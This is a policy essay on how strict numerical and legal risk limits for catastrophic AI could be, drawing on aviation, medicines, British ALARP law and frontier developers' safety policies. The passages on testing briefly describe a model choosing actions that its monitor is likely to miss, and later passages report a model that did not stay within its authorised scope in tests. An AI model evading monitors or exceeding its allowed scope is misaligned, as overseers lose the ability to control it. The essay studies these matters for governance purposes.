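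About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 600,000 deaths. A one-year delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the total risk of extinction by more than one in 13,000. Some critics of strict reactor rules therefore accept strict rules for AI, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports them when everyone could die.

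### Proving that a system meets the limit

Russell wants developers to demonstrate that a system has the necessary safety properties before they release it, as the makers of aircraft and medicines must. He says this in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, in response to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development.

Testing can't demonstrate that a system's failure probability is below a very small limit. If a system fails with probability p in each hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent, which takes about 3/p hours. For p = one in a billion, the test must run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. For Russell's limit on extinction, the equivalent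 is 300 million years.

Developers can test many copies of a model at once more cheaply than aircraft makers can test many aircraft. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test, and because the copies share the same weights, a situation missing from the test could make them all fail together. The developer would have to repeat the test after changing the model. Attackers would also search for failures that the test had missed.

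Aviation meets its figure mainly by analyzing the design. Engineers list the ways an aircraft could suffer a catastrophe and trace each one back to the component failures that would have to occur together. They know from testing and service records how often a pump or a sensor fails. If two independent hydraulic pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Each component's failure rate is therefore high enough to measure by testing, and engineers multiply these rates to get the very small probability of a catastrophe.

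Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent and the list of them is complete. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control system relied on one sensor at a time, and the company's analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. Pilots didn't do so in two flights, and the crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Aviation authorities don't accept a calculated failure rate for software. They require developers to write down what the program must do, trace the code to those requirements and test it thoroughly, with the strictest process for the most critical functions.

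AI developers have no equivalent for either method. A large model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and engineers can't check the rules its weights encode against a list of requirements because they didn't write those rules. Adding a second model to monitor the first resembles adding a second pump, but models trained on similar data by similar methods may miss the same things. If the first model attempts a dangerous action in one of every 10,000 tasks, and the monitor misses one dangerous action in 100 in testing, the combined rate of undetected dangerous actions is one in a million. That figure holds only if the monitor does no worse on the actions the first model attempts than it did in testing. A model that tried to avoid detection would choose actions the monitor was likely to miss.

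The standard for medicines is easier to meet but much less strict. Companies commonly test a new drug on a few thousand people before approval. By the same statistical rule, a trial of 3,000 patients with no deaths from the drug can't rule out that it kills one patient in 2,000. Regulators accept this uncertainty because the patients are ill, doctors can watch for trouble, and the agency can withdraw the drug. A developer could meet a similar standard for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but not for a system that might escape human control, since nobody could count on withdrawing it.

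If a regulator enforced Russell's limit today, no developer could show that a system capable of causing extinction complied, so the limit would ban such systems until someone found a way to prove them safe. Russell accepts this. He thinks safe superintelligence is possible through a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the industry isn't following, and he would like chips that check whether software is safe before running it. The regulator would still have to decide which systems are capable of causing extinction, because testing couldn't prove that a spam filter met a one-in-a-billion limit either.

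## Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the burden of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This duty, known as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), replaces a numerical limit, so nobody has to prove that a system meets a tiny one. An inspector can enforce it without knowing whether an AI system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a million or one in a billion. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, bases the test on what more the operator could do to reduce the risk, and why it shouldn't do it.

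### The mine case and the 1974 Act

The courts worked out the meaning of the duty in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a widow sued after her husband, a miner, died in a fall on an underground road. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary of the case, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

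Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "in money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The owner had a defence only if the two were in gross disproportion, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count. HSE, which enforces the duty in most British workplaces, still bases its guidance on these two passages. It acknowledges that the courts have said little else about what the duty means.

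The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the duty to employers in general. HSE's guidance *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that section 2 of the Act protects a company's workers and section 3 protects everyone else. An employer on trial has to prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal ruled in a 1993 case against the Science Museum that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so prosecutors don't have to wait for an injury.

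The Act covers all employers in Great Britain, so section 3 presumably applies to an AI developer in London. It is much less certain that section 3 would cover an attack that a stranger carries out with a model's help. HSE expects employers to consider only dangers they can reasonably foresee and can control or mitigate.

The duty has survived a challenge in the EU Court of Justice. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure their workers' safety and did not include the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". The European Commission took Britain to court in 2005 for including them in its law. Agence Europe's *Court accepts “reasonably practicable” qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (2007) reports the Commission's claim that the phrase gave employers an escape clause. The court dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom*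 (2007). It held that the directive did not make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault, so the Commission had not proved that the British wording broke EU law.

HSE announced in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) that the court had upheld "one of the key elements of British health and safety law". The ruling is narrower than this suggests, because the court decided that the Commission had failed to prove its case, and the directive concerned workers. The judgment is not evidence that the gross disproportion test gives the public enough protection from a catastrophe.

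### The three regions

The duty alone sets no maximum risk. HSE added one in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended a scheme for nuclear power to other hazards. The scheme, which HSE (1988) had drawn up after the Sizewell B inquiry, divides risks into three regions.

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity stops whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue |
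| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The operator reduces the risk as far as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty still applies |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when people put up with it in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, in the belief that someone is controlling it properly. The term does not mean that the risk is acceptable.

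HSE chose not to rely only on weighing costs against benefits, because that method sets no upper bound on risk and HSE believes that society finds some risks unacceptable because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". A regulator could quote this passage to support banning an AI system that might kill everyone. But HSE has rarely banned anything. One of its few examples is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen Britain prohibited in 1967 because employers could not reliably control workers' exposure to it.

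HSE says its upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 about one in 21,400 construction workers died in accidents at work, about a twentieth of the maximum for workers, and even in mining and quarrying it was one in 14,600. So in ordinary British industry the upper limit seldom decides what a company must do. These figures don't prove that the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable made the industries safe, since better machinery and a general decline in accidents would also have put them far below the limit.

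### How large a disproportion counts as gross

The disproportion factor is how many times greater than its benefit a measure's cost must be before the operator can refuse it. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor, but its inspectors use rules of thumb. HSE says its nuclear inspectors started from figures it gave the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987, which were up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* states that a factor above ten is unlikely even in its example of a major explosion. Slides from a meeting of British pipeline operators, UKOPA (2006), put the factor at "rarely" more than about 30. None of these documents derives its figure from evidence about what people want or what saves the most lives.

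The checklist's example of how to use the factor is a chemical plant that will run for another 25 years, with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340.

1. Preventing a death is worth £1,336,800, so eliminating the risk to the 20 people is worth 20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25, or £6,684.
2. The same sum for the injuries, using lower values, gives about £2,600.
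3. The total benefit is about £9,300.
4. With a factor of ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

That is about £3,700 a year for a plant that could kill 20 people. The amount is small because the explosion is unlikely. Without the factor, it would be £370 a year.

### The same sum for an AI catastrophe

Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of everyone in the United States dying by one in 10,000. In a population of 340 million, that prevents 34,000 expected deaths, a benefit of $340 billion at $10 million per death. If developers must spend up to ten times the benefit, a developer could have to spend up to $3.4 trillion, or about 12 percent of a year's US GDP.

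No developer could easily pay that, but HSE doesn't accept a company's inability to pay as an excuse. If it did, poor companies could expose people to more danger than rich ones. A developer that couldn't afford a reasonably practicable measure would therefore have to do without the system.

| Reduction in the chance that everyone in the US dies | Expected deaths prevented | Value at $10 million each | Most a developer would have to spend, with a factor of 10 |
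|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $340 billion | $3.4 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 340 | $3.4 billion | $34 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.4 | $34 million | $340 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.034 | $340,000 | $3.4 million |

At these stakes the duty can require extremely expensive precautions. A developer that would lose $20 billion in revenue by testing for six more months would still have to do the testing if it lowered the risk by more than about one in 1.7 million. The cost may also be smaller than the developer thinks. HSE doesn't count the full value of oil that a platform leaves in the ground during repairs, because the company can sell it later. Similarly, a developer could count the whole $20 billion only if the delay lost it those customers permanently.

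The result depends almost entirely on the estimated reduction in risk. Raising the factor from two to 30 increases the required spending fifteenfold, whereas the range of reductions in the table changes it a millionfold. AI developers lack the component records that a chemical plant's engineers would use to estimate the reduction.

Suppose a monitoring system would halve the risk of extinction. If that risk is 3 percent by 2100, the median estimate from AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the duty would require a developer to spend up to $510 trillion to protect Americans. At the forecasters' median of 0.38 percent, the maximum would be $65 trillion, still more than twice the country's yearly output. A developer who thought the risk was one in a million would have to spend at most $17 billion. Someone who expects the monitoring to make no difference would conclude that the developer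 doesn't have to spend anything on it.

Under HSE's rule for uncertain estimates, an operator whose estimate might be wrong by a factor of three can't refuse a measure merely because its cost exceeds the gross level by less than that factor. Estimates for AI catastrophes differ by a factor of thousands, so a developer could hardly ever justify a refusal. When nobody knows how likely an event is, HSE's 2001 approach is to assume that it will happen and concentrate on the consequences. If the consequence is extinction, this would justify any measure that might help even slightly, making the duty as demanding as maximin. The duty covers only foreseeable dangers, which excludes far-fetched scenarios, but someone still has to judge which scenarios are far-fetched.

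The spending the duty can require is limited, because safety measures can't remove more risk than there is. If the whole risk is one in 10,000, the duty can't require more than $3.4 trillion in total.

There is also an argument against raising the factor much above ten. Broughel and Viscusi's cutoff, above which a rule's cost causes more deaths than the rule prevents, is eight to 13 times the value of a statistical life that they used. A factor of ten is in the middle of that range only by coincidence, since HSE chose it decades earlier for other reasons, but the cutoff suggests that a factor of 30 could cause more deaths than it prevents.

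In HSE's analysis, the duty counts only the operator's own costs. A railway company, for instance, doesn't have to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, though HSE thinks the government should. An AI developer following the same rule couldn't refuse to delay a model by arguing that patients would die waiting for medicines it might discover. This removes an excuse that companies would be tempted to exaggerate, but a government relying on the duty would have to consider those patients separately, perhaps when it decides which systems the duty covers.

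### Whether the duty still needs an anchor

The duty seems to make existing limits unnecessary, which appeals to people who distrust them. But British practice relies on existing figures in several places, including HSE's upper limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a single site. That limit came from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where homes stood near a group of large industrial installations. Investigators estimated the risk, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE then turned the ministers' judgement into a general limit. It warned that the figure might not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and an AI catastrophe is even less like an accident at an industrial site.

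The calculation also needs a value for preventing a death. HSE took its 2001 figure of about £1 million from road safety and doubled it for cancer. In the AI example, the 2003 value of £1,336,800 would lower the maximum spending from $3.4 trillion to about £450 billion. That is still a very large sum, so the choice of value matters less than the estimate of risk. There are still doubts about applying such values to extinction, as there are with the economic models.

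What counts as practicable depends on what an industry can do. HSE's inspectors seldom calculate anything, and mostly compare a company's precautions with established good practice, such as a guard on a moving blade. ONR accepts that good practice is less helpful for novel hazards, where it is usually only a starting point. AI developers know most about what is possible, so they could end up writing the standard inspectors judge them by. HSE says that a practice may not be good enough even if the whole industry follows it, and that the regulator decides, but this protects the public only if the regulator knows enough to disagree with the companies.

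The most serious difficulty is that the duty permits a very dangerous activity if no safer way of doing it exists. HSE says it couldn't reject a design if the business could not achieve its essential purpose without it, though it expects such cases to be rare. Suppose a company wants to build a superintelligent system that would carry a one-in-200 chance of extinction over ten years even with every affordable safeguard. With those safeguards, the company would meet its duty, and only an upper limit on risk would stop it. The yearly risk of about one in 2,000 is five times the most that Britain tolerates for a member of the public, so the British framework would forbid the project, but only because it includes a numerical limit.

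A court could avoid this by counting "don't build it" as one of the available measures. In the earlier example where AI is worth $800 trillion to people now alive, ordinary cost-benefit analysis allowed a 1 percent chance of extinction. If refusing to build were a measure that cost $800 trillion, a factor of ten would lower the highest acceptable risk to 0.1 percent. The duty would then produce its own limit, though that limit would still depend on the value of a life, the factor and a forecast of AI's benefits. HSE's guidance doesn't treat the duty this way.

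The duty helps most with the smaller risks on which existing limits disagree, because it makes the choice among those limits matter less. A regulator could forbid anything above the loosest limit and require developers to keep reducing the risk below it. Even at the strictest limit, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing everyone in the world, a system would cause eight expected deaths a year. With a factor of ten, its developer would have to spend up to $800 million a year on any measure that removed the risk.

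### Proof and improvement

Supporters of the duty can reply that the burden of proof matters more than these borrowed figures. In Britain the operator has to show that it has done enough, whereas in the Benzene case the burden was on the regulator. HSE also expects the operator to choose cautious estimates or explain why it hasn't. Under this duty, an AI developer would have to explain why it had rejected each further precaution, without a regulator first having to prove that the precaution was necessary.

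The burden of proof helps only if someone examines the proof in time. The widow in *Edwards* sued after her husband's death, but that remedy would not work for a catastrophe that left no one to sue. Nuclear operators have to make their argument beforehand. Their licences require an adequate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe, and ONR expects it to show that the operator has reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. Where the law requires a safety case, HSE can also reject it or stop further work. Applying the duty to AI would therefore require a regulator that could use similar powers before a model's release, and perhaps before its training, since some dangers may arise during training.

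Another reply is that the duty becomes stricter as safety technology improves. Once an aircraft design meets the one-in-a-billion rule, the rule requires nothing more, whereas the British duty can oblige companies to adopt a new method that makes a higher standard affordable, without any change in the law. ONR tells operators to revisit their risk assessments periodically and to compare old facilities with modern good practice.

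However, an old plant can remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding a safeguard to an existing plant usually costs more than including it in a new design. The same would hold for AI models, because a developer can often add a safeguard to a model on its own servers at little cost but can't change copies of the weights that other people have downloaded. HSE expects operators to consider a project's whole life at the design stage, so before publishing the weights, a developer would have to deal with dangers that could arise later.

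This flexibility creates uncertainty. A company can check whether it meets a numerical limit, but it may not know that it has failed to do everything reasonable until an inspector or a judge says so. In 2025, HSE announced that it was reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### Reasonableness in the EU AI Act and AI safety cases

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required developers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino called this unworkable, because a developer can nearly always do something more, whatever it costs. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness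 and allowed for weighing costs against benefits. They drew on negligence law and EU rules for medical devices to explain what a reasonable judgement would involve. They also wanted regulators and affected people to take part in deciding which risks are acceptable, because that is a judgement about values.

The EU's 2024 AI Act follows their advice only in part. Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, but it requires the developer to reduce them "as far as technically feasible" through design. This standard is closer to the American test for cotton dust than to gross disproportion, since it leaves no obvious place for cost. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, but the article does not include a test for acceptability. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not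 specify how far they must go.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the most direct recommendation of the British principle for catastrophic AI risk in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety cases for AI. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from industries such as nuclear power without adopting enough of the practice. Researchers usually argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it, whereas engineers in those industries also have to justify the decisions they made from the start of the design.

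Feakins and colleagues use the principle to solve a problem with risk assessments, which combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Extinction seems to be infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of it would outweigh everything else. If developers only had to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, they could release a system once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate.

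This solves the problem only if the severity is finite. If extinction were an infinite loss, no cost could be disproportionate to preventing it and the duty would never end. Putting a value on each life means the duty does end, though possibly only after trillions of dollars have been spent. The passage is a few sentences long and doesn't calculate where the duty would end. It also leaves the decision to the "risk owner", who would normally be the developer, and doesn't mention the upper limit that HSE placed above the duty.

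The principle is more useful in another of their examples, a model's ability to help someone make weapons. The ability comes partly from the training data, which is too large for developers to remove every dangerous document. They can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, train it further when that proves imperfect, and then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the British duty, a regulator could ask at each step why the developer had not done more, such as filtering another category of documents. The developer could often answer by showing what the filtering would cost and how much it helped in tests, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

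*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would also make developers prove that their systems are safe, but by meeting numerical limits set by regulators. Its illustrative limit is one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control. A developer that met such a limit would not have to do more, even if a cheap precaution could reduce the risk further. If the harm were the death of everyone in the United States, a one-in-100,000 chance would mean 3,400 expected deaths. With a factor of ten, the British duty would require spending up to $340 billion more to remove that risk.

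## What AI developers and governments do without an agreed limit

No frontier developer yet works under a numerical limit like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed. Each company decides when a risk is too high, using a policy that it writes and can revise.

### What developers call too much risk

The most detailed comparison of these policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them in December 2025. Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI divided good risk management into 65 criteria and gave each company between 0 and 100 percent on each one. A policy that didn't mention a criterion scored zero, one that addressed it with few details scored 25, and one that addressed it well but with important gaps scored 50. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the scores.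 Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18.

Defining a risk tolerance was one of the companies' weakest areas. To score well, a company had to describe the harm it won't accept, set a maximum probability for that harm, and explain how it chose the figure. Only Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored above 10 percent, mostly for describing the harm.

| Developer | What its policy treats as severe or unacceptable | Score for setting a risk tolerance |
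|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 22% |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined | Below 10% |

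None of these policies includes a probability, and their severity thresholds differ. An attack that killed 500 people would count under xAI's definition but probably not under OpenAI's.

The thresholds that trigger safeguards are mostly vague too. Many depend on whether a model gives an attacker "meaningful uplift", an increase in the ability to cause harm, without specifying how large the increase must be. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. This leaves executives to decide what is acceptable. OpenAI's policy makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

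Some policies have become vaguer over time. Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as AI speeding up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It now refers only to "historical rates". xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August, left the thresholds out. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, but neither company explained these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they were meant to correct the policies or weaken them.

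The overall scores deserve some caution. SaferAI took its criteria from its own staff's proposal, by Campos and colleagues, and it helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI scored them almost equally. The scores also measure only written policies, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy. The lack of probabilities in the policies is much firmer evidence, because anyone can check it by reading them.

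### Why developers measure capability instead

Developers say, as Koessler and colleagues did, that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to limit them directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading developers, makes this argument in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) and calls capability thresholds an effective compromise until better estimates exist.

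The Forum is right about the estimates, and SaferAI's scores support it. A policy that combined the best practice of all twelve companies would score only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75 percent on governance. The researchers suggest that companies have neglected governance methods that other industries already use, while the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. But poor estimates also weaken the case for any particular capability threshold, because a company that can't estimate how likely an attack would be with a given model can't show that its threshold comes early enough.

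Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability tests also don't measure changes outside the laboratory. Suppose a model raises the success rate of attempts to make a pathogen from 1 percent to 2 percent. If ten groups try each year, the model adds one success every ten years, and if 100 groups try, it adds one a year. The test result is the same, but the risk is ten times higher with 100 groups. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for monitoring such changes.

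Ziosi and colleagues found that companies also use their thresholds differently. When a model reaches a threshold, some companies stop its release, while others require stricter safeguards. Many leave out a safety margin, the distance between the threshold and the point of real danger. A margin matters because testers may miss some of a model's capabilities, and users may later give it tools that make it more capable.

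Google has an early-warning level for some risks. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) report that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model crossed the level for cyberattacks in 2025, and that Google sped up its work on safeguards in response. They welcome the disclosure but object that Google alone chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it, and decided what to do next. Makers of food and medicines can't do this, because independent bodies set and enforce the limits. An independent body for AI would have no better risk estimates than the companies, at least at first, but it would have no commercial interest in releasing a model.

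### How marginal risk lets the total rise

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, in four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a competitor's model that is already available.
2. Estimate the yearly chance of a given harm with only the baseline available.
3. Estimate the same chance with the new model released as well.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second, and release the model if the difference is small enough.

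Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people is 2 in 100,000 without AI. Three companies release models one after another, and each accepts raising that chance by up to 5 in 100,000 above its level with the models competitors have already released.

| Release | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Increase over what was available | Increase over a world without AI |
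|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 4, passes | 4, passes |
| Company B | 6 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 | 4, passes | 8, fails |
| Company C | 10 in 100,000 | 14 in 100,000 | 4, passes | 12, fails |

Every release passes, but the chance of an attack is now seven times what it was. At about one in 7,000 a year, it is above the British transport limit, the loosest of the eight industrial limits for accidents of that size. Company C's model passes only because A and B released theirs first. If C had gone first, its model would have added 12 in 100,000 and failed the company's own test. A company with a dangerous model therefore gains by letting its rivals release theirs first.

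Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They found that companies compared their models with different baselines (human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's), so the same model could pass at one company and fail at another.

Several policies let developers judge their own risk by comparison with competitors. Under the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored, if a rival developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one when it revised its policy. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a second model with the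 same ability might never cross it.

The argument for these clauses is reasonable. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, withholding another protects nobody, and a careful company that holds back may lose ground to a careless one. This may justify one company's decision, but it fails as a rule for the whole industry, because the rival's model may itself have been released because it passed the same kind of test. Only a regulator or an agreement among the companies can limit the total risk.

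Comparing a new system with existing ones is not itself a mistake. European transport regulation does this under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "at least as good overall". A new system must carry no more risk than the existing state of the art, so the baseline can fall but never rise. All three releases in the example would fail that test.

### The arms-race argument

Khlaaf and West blame rivalry between countries as well as between companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they point out that Starr and his colleagues worked on nuclear risk during an arms race with the Soviet Union and still asked how safe was safe enough. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups now cite a race with China and speculative threats to human existence as reasons to adopt AI quickly in defence and infrastructure, before society has settled what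 risk to accept. Military engineering standards influence civilian ones, so a lower standard in one may spread to the other. They think rapid adoption could also defeat its purpose, because unreliable AI in defence systems would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit.

They also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person. AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, and safety engineers have always judged a machine by the harm its failures cause.

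The clauses on marginal risk are good evidence that competition affects safety standards. Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" suggests the same reasoning. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the comment in a list of complaints about the company, which thezvi repeats in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Khlaaf and West's history is less convincing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, almost thirty years after commercial reactors began running, so nuclear power also went ahead before anyone had agreed on a goal. Concern about extinction also does not always favour haste. Kent and Russell both used it to argue for limits far stricter than those of any existing industry.

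### Current policies, codes and laws

The main documents now in use are the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, laws in California and New York, and an accord that the White House and six technology companies signed in September 2026. None of them sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

| Document | Kind of standard |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since version 3.0 | Qualitative, with published judgements such as "low" risk |
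| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as scored in 2025 | Qualitative, with a figure for severity |
| EU code of practice | Each company defines and justifies its own |
| California's SB 53 | Qualitative, with a figure for severity |
| New York's RAISE Act | Qualitative, with disclosure duties similar to California's |
| White House accord | Neither a probability nor a qualitative level of risk |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, and SaferAI contrasts this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

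Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions in words. It says the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that they pursue in most situations) that nobody has detected. It also says catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for chances of 5 to 20 percent. If Anthropic meant 5 percent, and "somewhat likely" meant 60 percent, the chance of unmitigated misalignment would be 2 percent. If "very unlikely" meant one in 10,000, that chance would be one in 25,000. Other steps in the argument, such as the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, would lower both figures. But the words alone fit both a risk that every industrial limit would forbid and one that several would allow. According to thezvi, METR questioned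 the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

Some of Anthropic's safety goals are easier to check. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed a goal it had set for January 2027. The goal was to build an internal method that could defeat its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find flaws. This is a real test, but it compares Anthropic only with people who joined its programme, and a state with a large team might do better. The result also doesn't show how often an attack would succeed.

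Under its policy, OpenAI promises to halt further development at its "critical" capability level until adequate safeguards exist. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company can therefore hold a model back without a numerical limit. But outsiders don't know how often the model exceeded that scope, or what rate OpenAI would have accepted.

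The EU's code comes closest to requiring a stated tolerance. A company that signs it must define when it considers a systemic risk acceptable, usually by tiers of model capability, and justify that definition. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable by that definition. Ziosi and colleagues note that the company must also include a safety margin for errors in its tests, changes in the model and safeguards that fail. It may express its estimates as percentages or in words such as "moderate", so it doesn't have to state a probability. The company must give its policy to the EU's AI Office, so at least one outside body reads the justification.

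California's law makes large developers publish their policies and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of those policies. What counts as a violation is still unclear. The law covers a catastrophic risk only if it is "foreseeable and material", and it uses the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds common in AI laws. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds. A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so the fines may encourage companies to write vaguer policies.

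New York came closer to a general safety standard. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have interpreted that phrase much as British courts interpret "reasonably practicable". The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's disclosure-based approach.

The White House accord sets out voluntary procedures. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check whether a company followed its own rules, but the accord sets no common level of risk for the auditor to apply.

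### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds became relevant soon afterwards. The company reaches it when AI's contribution to AI research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The threshold is a number, but it measures speed, and nobody knows how much a doubling adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it might soon reach this threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it hadn't always noticed a significant acceleration promptly, and might miss one in future. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of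 progress", and not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model itself didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

As Zinner observes, the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast also provides a kind of safety margin. But the forecast was Anthropic's own, and an outsider could hardly have shown that the company should have made it in October or could have waited until the following spring. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, the measures that follow include wider monitoring of the models' behavior, stronger computer security and more testing for weaknesses.

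Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial when the leading American companies are often only months apart. The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the arms-race argument, because Anthropic accepted a competitive disadvantage that no law required. However, the number of flaws fixed doesn't show how many remain, and Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how much the delay reduces risk.

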